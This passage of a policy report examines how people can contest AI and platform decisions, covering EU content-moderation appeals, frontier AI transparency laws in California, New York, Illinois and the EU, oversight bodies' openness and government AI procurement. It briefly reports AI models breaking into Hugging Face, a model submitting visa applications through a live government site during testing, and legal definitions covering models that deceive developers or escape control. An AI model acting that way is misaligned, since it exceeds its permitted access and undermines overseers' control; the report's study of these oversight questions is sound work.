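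One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, publishes detailed figures. It is based in Dublin and began with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Its first figures are in its *Transparency Report* (2025), and its latest are in *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), published in November.

| Period | Disputes received | Platform overruled in | Out of |
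|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to August 2025 | Nearly 10,000 | More than three-quarters | All decisions (over 1,500) |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | More than 24,000 | 59% | Decisions where the centre could review the content (nearly 3,000) |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | 43,000 | About three-quarters | Decisions where the centre could review the content |

The periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added. The centre has received more than 65,000 disputes since it opened. Demand has clearly grown fast, but the percentages are harder to interpret.

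In the first period, platforms often failed to supply the deleted post or details of the suspended account. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* explains that the centre then often ruled for the user. Some of the users' early wins therefore reflect a platform's failure to cooperate rather than a mistake in its original decision. YouTube supplied no content, and the centre decided only 29 of the 343 eligible disputes about it.

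The 59% in the second period is a better measure of mistakes, but it covers only a small share of the disputes received. Of the 24,000 disputes, just over 12,000 were within the centre's scope. The centre issued decisions on more than 10,000 of them, but could review the disputed content in fewer than 3,000, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. It therefore reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform in about 1,700 disputes, roughly 7% of those it received.

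Even a complete and accurate record of appeals would not be enough to estimate how often platforms are wrong, because it covers only the decisions that people appealed. Some people with strong cases may not appeal because they don't know the centre exists, while others may appeal with weak cases because they lose nothing by trying. Estimating a platform's error rate would require a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody challenged.

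Sullivan and colleagues argue that funding the bodies through fees rewards them for handling many disputes, not for handling them well. A body known for siding with users would presumably attract more users, and so more fees. This is a reason to be cautious about high overturn rates, but not evidence that anyone has inflated them. Sullivan and colleagues call for empirical research.

These bodies' rulings are also not binding on platforms under the DSA, so a user can have a decision overturned and still not get the account back.

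### The rule behind the decision

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the second period, lists the disputes that the centre accepts. A user can complain about a removed post, page or group, a suspended account, or a harmful post that the platform left up. Each dispute is about one decision on one item, and the list has no category for users who object to the rule itself.

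This matters because platforms mostly enforce their own rules. According to Commission figures quoted by Stieffatre, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced a platform's terms and conditions, and the rest removed content reported as illegal. Users who win have often shown that a platform misapplied its own rules. For example, Euronews (2026) reports that the centre overruled platforms in 70% of 1,400 cases where they had left up reported hate speech, and presents this as platforms failing to enforce their own policies.

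Facebook's former "real name" policy, described in *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), shows how an individual can win while the practice continues. The policy required people to use the name on their driving licence or credit card, and Facebook's software kept suspending Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back and many others appealed, but the suspensions continued. Facebook changed its process only after the community took the story to the press.

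The appeals did not change the software because reviewers could decide them without examining it. In the Brown Eyes case, the reviewer only had to find out whether that was the man's real name. It was, so the reviewer could restore his account without asking why the software flagged so many Native American names. An appeals body could ask that question if it compared its cases and reported patterns to the platform, but somebody would have to give it that job. Otherwise, a company can resolve every complaint without changing how it treats people who don't complain.

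People in the experiments often wanted to challenge more than their own case. Vaccaro's participants used their appeals to object to the purpose of moderation, to automation and to the system's inconsistency. Before the main loan experiment, Yurrita's team asked 58 people what they would contest, and 28 named the factors behind the decision or the weight given to each. Surprisingly, then, Wang's job seekers cared least about the bias audit, the only safeguard offered that examined the whole system. Wang and colleagues point out that an audit gives a rejected applicant nothing to use. People may well care about the rules a system applies but see little value in a check they can't start or take part in.

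Some scholars would let people object earlier. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) contrasts appeals after a decision with challenges to a system's design before anyone uses it. It cites the legal scholar Marco Almada, who wants people who will be affected by a system to be able to contest its assumptions at each stage of development. In the loan example, people could have argued about the weight given to age before the bank rejected anyone.

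### Appeals against frontier developers

The DSA now applies to at least one frontier developer. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's users still do not get the appeals described above, because the law grants those against online platforms, such as Facebook, but not against search engines. If lawmakers extended the appeals to search engines, a user could perhaps challenge a closed account, but the hospitals worried about Northlake's hacking model still could not appeal, because they have no post or account in dispute.

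Appeals also depend on someone being able to undo the decision. A platform can restore a post a month later with little lost. But if a reviewer decided after a month that Northlake should have tested its safeguards before releasing its model, criminals might already have used the model to break into a hospital's computer systems. A challenge to that kind of decision has to come before the release, or at least be quick enough to limit the damage.

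One part of the European system would transfer well. When a platform gives Appeals Centre Europe nothing to review, the centre can rule for the user. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* similarly argues that the burden of proof should fall on the operator of an AI system, not on the person contesting its decision. Under such a rule, Northlake would have to produce a dated report from its outside testers or lose the case, and the hospitals would not have to prove what happened inside the company.

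## What the transparency laws require and who sees the results

Lawmakers have relied more on disclosure than on appeals for frontier models. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers to disclose how they handle severe risks, though often only to a public authority. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has set duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

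The three state laws are very similar. An analysis for the California State Assembly traces SB 53 to a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a working group for recommendations, and SB 53 follows them with what the analysis calls a "very light-touch approach". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have used it as one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version of New York's law has lower fines than earlier drafts and no longer includes independent audits or whistleblower protections.

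All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The laws therefore do not cover a closed account or a biased answer. The EU's rules cover more risks, including harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

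The EU's AI Act gives every developer of a general-purpose model some basic duties, and gives more to those whose models may pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, but they may choose another method, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

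| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same | Same | All general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
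| To the public | Safety framework; changes and reasons within 30 days; transparency report by the time of release | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report within 30 days | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of the safety framework and model report in some cases |
| To an authority | Critical incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Critical incidents within 72 hours; same summaries; ownership statement every two years | As New York, but ownership statement every year; redacted audit report | Technical documents on request; under the Code, full framework, model report before release, and serious incidents, some within two days |
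| To an auditor | Nothing | Nothing | All material reasonably necessary for a yearly audit, without redactions | No yearly audit; under the Code, model access for independent evaluators |
| To business customers | Nothing beyond what is public | Same | Same | Under the Code, technical documents within 14 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
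| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |

In the three states, developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But only the larger developers can be fined for breaking these rules, and a single $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

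The states also define a critical incident narrowly. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model only if someone is hurt or killed. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. An AI agent that breaks into another company's network without injuring anyone may not count. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

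### How a company's promise becomes law

SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally. According to the text in AGORA, the company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish this framework. A company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, even if nobody gets hurt. A misleading statement about compliance is a separate violation, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

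The state does not have to approve the framework, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. SB 53 requires Northlake, the invented developer, to keep its promise of outside testing. But Northlake could have promised only to "consider outside testing where appropriate", and that promise would be almost impossible to break. The law requires Northlake to describe its approach to outside assessment, but apparently not to hire anyone.

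A developer can also change its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but not to warn anyone beforehand. On a plain reading, Northlake could drop its promise on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. A careful reader might notice sooner, because the transparency report due by the release must summarise what the company did to follow its framework.

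The duty to give reasons is still an improvement on purely voluntary commitments, although nobody has to find the reasons convincing.

New York requires slightly more. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, so a vague one is riskier for the developer. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules to carry out the law, and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that names its main owners and its contacts for officials. Illinois has a similar rule. These filings are a little like licences, but officials cannot use them to reject a model as unsafe, and the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

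### What developers may black out

In all three states, a developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell that something is missing and roughly what it was.

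None of the laws lets a reader contest a redaction or assigns an independent body to check it. An attorney general could argue that an excessively redacted document does not comply with the law, but would have trouble proving a redaction unnecessary without knowing what it hid. In this respect the state laws fall short of the freedom of information law for companies that Cohen and Suzor suggest.

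Developers can also leave out much without redacting it, because the transparency report needs only summaries of risk assessments and their results. Northlake could report that its model stayed below the hacking threshold without publishing any test transcripts. Some documents never reach the public, because all three states exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from their public records laws. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

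Illinois adds a requirement that developers publish their summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier for outsiders to compare one company's claims with another's, or with its own earlier ones.

### Reports from inside the company

The hospitals worried about Northlake's model cannot find out whether an outside team tested it, but some Northlake employees know. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that it is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

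Making the framework binding helps these employees too. A safety tester who knows that Northlake never hired an outside team can report a broken promise without showing that the model is dangerous. If the company has followed its framework but the tester thinks the framework is too weak, the tester would need reasonable cause to believe that the weakness creates a specific and substantial danger.

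If the company then dismisses the tester, and the tester sues and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the tester anyway. The court can block retaliation while the case continues and make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their directors every quarter. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees.

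Illinois has copied much of this, but not the rules on proof or legal fees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the internal channel as an improvement on California, although California's law already requires the same one. The more important addition is a sentence in the state's general Whistleblower Act that bans retaliation against any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of SB 315. Other parts of that section protect disclosures to particular recipients, such as a supervisor or a government agency, but this sentence does not limit who may receive the information. Unlike California's new protections, it might therefore cover an engineer who talks to a journalist, though a court would have to decide.

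New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. In the EU, the AI Office has launched a secure reporting tool for people who work with a developer.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is formally called, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but two of the main duties start later:

- From 1 January 2027, large developers must file their ownership statements. The Act sets no later date for incident reports, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks or whistleblower protections, so these should start then too.
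- From 1 January 2028, large developers must have a framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

One passage in Davis Wright Tremaine's summary seems to put the incident and transparency reports in 2028 as well, but the Act sets that date only for the framework and the audit. There may still be some confusion in 2027, because a large developer's transparency report must summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not yet require. This should matter little in practice, since California already requires such a framework.

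The auditor must have experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. These rules partly match what Cohen and Suzor recommended for AI audits. However, the Act does not require developers to change auditors periodically, and it does not expressly stop auditors from selling them other services. The developer also chooses its own auditor.

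The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. For security, the developer can make the auditor read the documents at its offices and restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material lapses and assess its internal controls in detail. This would be a big improvement for the hospitals, because an auditor could look for a dated report from Northlake's outside testers and tell the public if there wasn't one.

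The hospitals might still wait a long time, because the audit happens once a year and the developer has another 30 days to publish the report. A model released just after one audit could be in use for most of a year before the next auditor examined the decision.

State officials may not see much more than the public does. The developer sends them a redacted copy, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The Act exempts any unredacted copy in officials' possession from the state's public records law, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some. It does not specify how, though a court might order a developer to hand one over in a lawsuit.

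The auditor checks whether a company obeys the rules and its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a company with a weak framework can get an excellent report. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there is no standard form of audit for frontier developers, so the first auditors will probably have to work out many of the methods themselves.

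*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) advises developers to consider a trial audit before the audit requirement takes effect. A trial audit would let companies fix problems, but the Act does not require them to publish it, so outsiders might never learn what the problems were.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, require access to them and order developers to fix problems, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and impose the fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). None of the three state laws lets officials test a model or take it off the market.

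The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after several incidents involving AI agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously raised a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

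The public gets much less than the AI Office does. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. This can help an author or photographer who suspects that a model learned from their work, but it reveals little about whether the model is safe. Companies that provide chatbots must also tell users that they are dealing with AI. The Code encourages but does not require developers to release their technical documents. They need to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only when this would help reduce risks, and models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt.

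Under the Code, the AI Office receives the unredacted safety framework within five business days of its final confirmation. In California, the public gets the framework, but parts of it may be redacted. Because the largest developers operate in both places, people in either can read the frameworks that California requires and the training summaries that the EU requires.

Companies that build products on a model also get more information than the public. A developer that follows the Code must give them the documents they need within 14 days, unless it has a legitimate reason for delay. A hospital that builds an appointment system on Northlake's model could therefore learn things that its patients could not.

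The Code also helps some outsiders gather their own evidence. After a model's release, developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, including ones with few safety restrictions, unless an equally safe model is already available. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly, and must normally let them publish within 30 business days. However, the developer sets and publishes the criteria for choosing evaluators, and can delay publication if it would increase a systemic risk.

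Enforcement powers do not ensure that the EU hears about a problem first. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, shortly before the new powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post. He reportedly wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

### Rights that the EU has postponed

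The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, including some that employers, schools, lenders and the police use. For many people, these rules matter more than those on general-purpose models because they cover decisions about individuals. Most were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

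The delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under that chapter, an organisation must tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions about them. Without that notice, a rejected job applicant may not know there is an AI decision to challenge. Some organisations, including public bodies, must also assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it.

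The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to certain decisions about them. Since this right depends on the high-risk category, it will probably have little practical effect until December 2027. The GDPR's right to "meaningful information" about automated decisions still applies.

Freshfields (2026) reports that companies will still have to register a system in an EU database even if they have decided for themselves that it is not high-risk, though with less paperwork. The Commission had proposed dropping this requirement, but the negotiators kept it. Registration should make it easier to find and question a company that has put its own system in the wrong category.

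### Whether a member of the public can start a case

All three states leave the fines to their attorneys general. California also lets employees sue over retaliation. The New York and Illinois laws state that they do not create a right for private people to sue over violations.

Members of the public can report a critical incident to each of the three states. Officials must review reports from developers, but only "may" review those from the public. The reporting form also includes a question about why the incident meets the legal definition. An outsider who sees a model behave strangely is unlikely to know whether it deceived its developer, or whether the deception increased a catastrophic risk.

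The three laws do not replace other legal claims. If criminals used Northlake's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could perhaps sue Northlake for negligence and use its published framework as evidence of the precautions it had promised. But the new laws don't give hospitals a way to sue before an attack happens.

The EU offers a more formal route. Any person or organisation can use the AI Office's complaint tool to report a suspected violation by the provider of an AI system that the office supervises. Those systems include products such as chatbots when the same company makes both the chatbot and its underlying model. Complaints about the model itself go through a separate channel, which is for companies that build on the model. The hospital with the appointment system could perhaps use that channel, but hospitals that had only been the target of attacks could not.

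A complaint is also weaker than a lawsuit. The Commission has promised to treat complaints confidentially, but its announcement includes no commitment to give complainants a decision or access to the evidence. The Code separately requires developers to provide a contact point for copyright holders and consider their complaints fairly, but the developer itself answers them.

### Flexible rules and self-written standards

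Supporters of SB 53 argue that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the problem as an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may be stuck with ineffective rules, but if they wait, people may suffer serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the relevant expertise. It also requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

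This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute. A law passed in 2024 might have required a test that newer models could recognise, whereas a company can replace its tests as soon as it learns that they no longer work. New York officials can also update some requirements through rules, without a new law. The fixed parts of the laws may become outdated sooner. Each year, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

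The argument also depends on somebody checking. SB 53 does not require an audit or allow officials to test a model, so California can verify much less than the EU can now or Illinois will be able to from 2028. Ziosi accepts that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined the California office that receives reports under SB 53, and another has joined Anthropic.

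The main objection is that companies write the standard officials enforce. Suppose one developer promises outside tests for every model and misses one, while another promises none and does none. Only the first has broken its framework, although the second may be taking the greater risk. Companies that want to avoid fines therefore have a reason to promise less or to make their promises vague.

Supporters can reply that frameworks are public, so customers, journalists and other developers can compare them, and a company that weakens its promises has to explain why in public. That pressure may prevent companies from obviously weakening their promises. It is less likely to help when every developer leaves out the same expensive precaution, because no framework would stand out in a comparison.

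The EU's Code deals with part of this problem. A developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must define measurable levels of risk, justify them, allow a safety margin for errors in its tests, and stop if the risk becomes unacceptable. The AI Office can then test the model itself. A developer can choose to comply with the law without following the Code, but it must still satisfy the AI Office, which can fine it up to 3% of its turnover.

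## How open the oversight bodies are

The EU's AI Office can fine a developer based on documents that the public will never see. Outsiders may not need copies if officials use such documents well, but they need a way to find out if officials do nothing. Whether they can find out depends on what the public bodies publish, what people can request under public records laws, and who can challenge an official decision in court.

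### What four offices know and publish

| Body | What it receives or finds | Duty to publish | Main barriers to a records request |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Yearly report on incidents, from January 2027 | Exemptions written into SB 53 |
| EU AI Office | Technical documents, model reports, incident reports, results of its own tests | List of models with systemic risk | Confidentiality duty in the AI Act; exceptions in EU access law |
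| UK AI Security Institute | Results of tests on models that developers let it examine | No specific duty | Exemptions for confidences, commercial interests and national security |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Results of tests, many under voluntary agreements | No specific duty | Exemptions for classified and confidential commercial information |

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law. On a plain reading, it does not exempt everything the office writes about them. A journalist could still ask how many reports the office has received or how it sorts them, though other exemptions might apply.

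The yearly report must contain anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The office may also send full incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal officials and other state agencies, so legislators may learn much more than voters.

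The AI Act requires the Commission to keep developers' information confidential to protect interests such as trade secrets, investigations and public security. Anyone in the EU can still request a document under the EU's general access law. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. Anyone whose request is refused can complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court. The hospitals worried about Northlake, the invented developer, could therefore formally challenge the secrecy, but they would have to argue for the release of a document they had not read.

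Officials also get information through agreements with AI companies. On 1 June 2026, before its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to the Mythos model, according to PPC Land (2026).

The UK institute has no statute of its own. In 2024 it said it would publish selected results but keep the details of its testing methods confidential, to reduce the risk of people manipulating the tests. This is sensible when models can recognise tests, but it often prevents outsiders from repeating the work. The institute is part of a government department, so people can request more information under the UK's Freedom of Information Act.

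The US centre, part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Anyone can download those models, so the centre did not need DeepSeek's permission to test them. It has to be more careful with an American company that gives it access to an unreleased model, because the company could refuse access to the next one.

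An executive order of June 2026 lets developers submit their most advanced models for federal vetting up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary (Fortune, 2026). According to the blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), the resulting framework offers companies confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property, and the threshold for choosing models is classified. If the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot check whether the government has overlooked a model that meets it.

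The promise of confidentiality could also block a records request. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Knight Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* explains that the Supreme Court widened that exemption in *FMI v. Argus Leader* (2019). The court held that the exemption covers commercial information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer that submits test records under the framework would seem to meet both conditions.

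### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Trump created a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

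The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. The meeting put Michael in charge of building a system for developers to report hacks and other incidents.

It is unclear whether developers must use that system. The administration began with a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six AI companies signed in September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website during testing. The task force then declared incident reporting a national security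 obligation for all AI companies, but its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A week later, NIST and two security agencies published incident practices that *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes as voluntary.

The task force gave the statement on mandatory reporting only to the news outlet Axios. It shared the announcement of its charter first with Semafor (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). A press exclusive is a poor way to announce a legal duty, because companies and the public cannot easily check the exact wording.

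The visa episode also shows that officials can add to a company's account. Anthropic's public report did not name the affected systems. A State Department official gave the number of applications, and said that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had compromised its systems.

The task force's own papers may be hard to get. FOIA covers federal agencies but not groups whose only job is to advise the president. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that a presidential task force on deregulation, led by the vice president, was not an agency under the act. Clayton's group might be treated the same way, although its leaders also run agencies that the act does cover. A requester could ask ODNI, the intelligence office that Clayton directs, by email or post, but ODNI would probably invoke the exemption for classified information and might argue that the papers belong to the White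 House.

The task force has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, which will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". This report is more likely to become public, because federal advisory committees must normally meet in public and make their reports available, with exceptions for secret material.

### What North Carolina can see and what residents can use

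Public bodies also run their own AI systems. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines what government policies on these systems let an affected person do. The economist Amartya Sen adopted the two Sanskrit words in the title, using *niti* for formal institutions and *nyaya* for what those institutions deliver to people.

The study distinguishes two properties of a policy. A policy has "procedural visibility" if it gives the state a record of its own AI systems, including the officials in charge of each one and any reviews. It has "public contestability" if it lets affected people find out that AI played a part in a decision, dispute the result and have mistakes corrected. Contestability requires that affected people have a right of their own, because officials may be the only people who can enforce a duty on an agency.

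Gaikwad and colleagues collected 49 documents published between 2020 and 2026, 31 from North Carolina and one from each of 18 other US states. They also interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before the state released its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards.

Two language models helped code the documents. One generated its own labels and sorted passages into the study's five themes, and the other matched the two sets of labels. A researcher compared every assignment the team kept with its source. Two researchers also coded a random sample of documents and agreed with the model on 97 of 100 yes-or-no judgments. These judgments covered only whether a theme appeared in a document, so the check is fairly coarse. The main findings do not depend on this check, because people read the important provisions and decided which were legally binding.

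| What a resident needs | What North Carolina had on 8 September 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A state that knows which AI it runs | Inventories and an oversight team in each Cabinet agency | In effect |
| Notice that AI was involved | Agencies "shall provide notice", but residents cannot enforce this | In effect as an internal duty |
| A way to challenge | Recommendation for a feedback mechanism by December 2026 | Advisory |
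| A way to get errors corrected | Recommendation for staff who pass concerns upwards by December 2027 | Advisory |

The researchers call this pattern visibility-first governance. The governor could order inventories and oversight teams without anyone else's approval, but enforceable rights generally required the legislature to act, and two relevant bills had stalled in committee. An inventory also fits into an existing office's routine, while a complaints process needs new staff and legal authority. One council member described the difference by saying, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates".

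North Carolina residents who lose public assistance can appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing, then a court, whether or not AI was involved. But if no one tells them AI was used, they may not think to question its role in the decision.

Even a duty to give notice can disappear quickly. In 2020 the federal government told its agencies to list their uses of AI. A 2024 memorandum also required notice, a chance to opt out, human review and appeals. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, human oversight and appeals, but dropped notice and the opt-out.

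An innocent explanation for the pattern is that a state has to know which systems it runs before it can tell people about them. Gaikwad and colleagues take this explanation seriously and propose testing it against the roadmap's own deadlines. If the state is working in stages, its feedback mechanism should specify who receives a concern and what that office can do about it. If officials instead cite the inventories as proof that people are already safe, the state will have gained what the researchers call "legitimacy before protection". They have not shown that this has happened.

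The evidence for the pattern comes from one state. The other 18 states each contributed a single report, which cannot show what else is in force there. In the documents they read, the researchers found no right to challenge AI's part in a decision, but they acknowledge that other laws could contain one. They interviewed only people who helped make the policy, one of whom said that vendors gave them more feedback than constituents did. That is a good reason to interview constituents next.

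The distinction also applies to frontier AI. California learns what developers do from incident reports, but a member of the public who sends one has no right to an investigation or a reply. North Carolina's stalled Senate Bill 735 has a similar design. It would require incident reports to the attorney general within 72 hours but give private people no general right to sue.

### When the government buys its AI

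Residents may learn from an inventory that an agency uses a system but be unable to find out how it works, because the system often belongs to a vendor. The Knight Institute essay cites a study of US federal agencies in which nearly half of 157 AI uses came from commercial vendors or partnerships with private companies.

The vendor can keep its system secret in several ways. FOIA covers only records that an agency "controls", and people have often interpreted this to exclude technology the agency licenses. The agency may have promised in the contract not to treat the software as an ordinary public record. Even if the agency plainly controls a copy, the vendor can claim that the copy contains trade secrets.

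This problem is older than AI. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, dozens of people requested records from NASA but could not get those held by United Space Alliance, the private contractor with major responsibility for the shuttle. By contrast, campaigners obtained a computer model that the Environmental Protection Agency used to set greenhouse gas policy.

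A benefits office that uses a frontier model would probably hold neither the weights nor the training data. It would hold the contract, its instructions to the model, and the letters it sent to claimants, and might hold the results of its own tests. These records are better targets for a records request than the model, and may also be more useful. A claimant can do more with an instruction to treat missing payslips as fraud than with the model's billions of weights.

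The Knight Institute essay proposes that agencies consider a vendor's openness when they compare bids, and make contracts conditional on sharing data. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues more broadly for using contracts this way, because once a city lets a system balance goals such as cost and fairness, an official who checks individual outputs is too late to question how the system weighs them. Santoro therefore wants vendors to demonstrate before they win a contract that their systems respect limits set by public bodies. A contract seems a good place for such terms because the vendor wants the government's business and doesn't have it yet.

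A US national security memorandum of June 2026 gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing rules so they could rapidly adopt advanced models from several vendors, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Having several vendors would make it easier for an agency to demand openness, but an agency in a hurry may prefer not to negotiate.

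### Who could challenge the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon designated one of its vendors, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from government work. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

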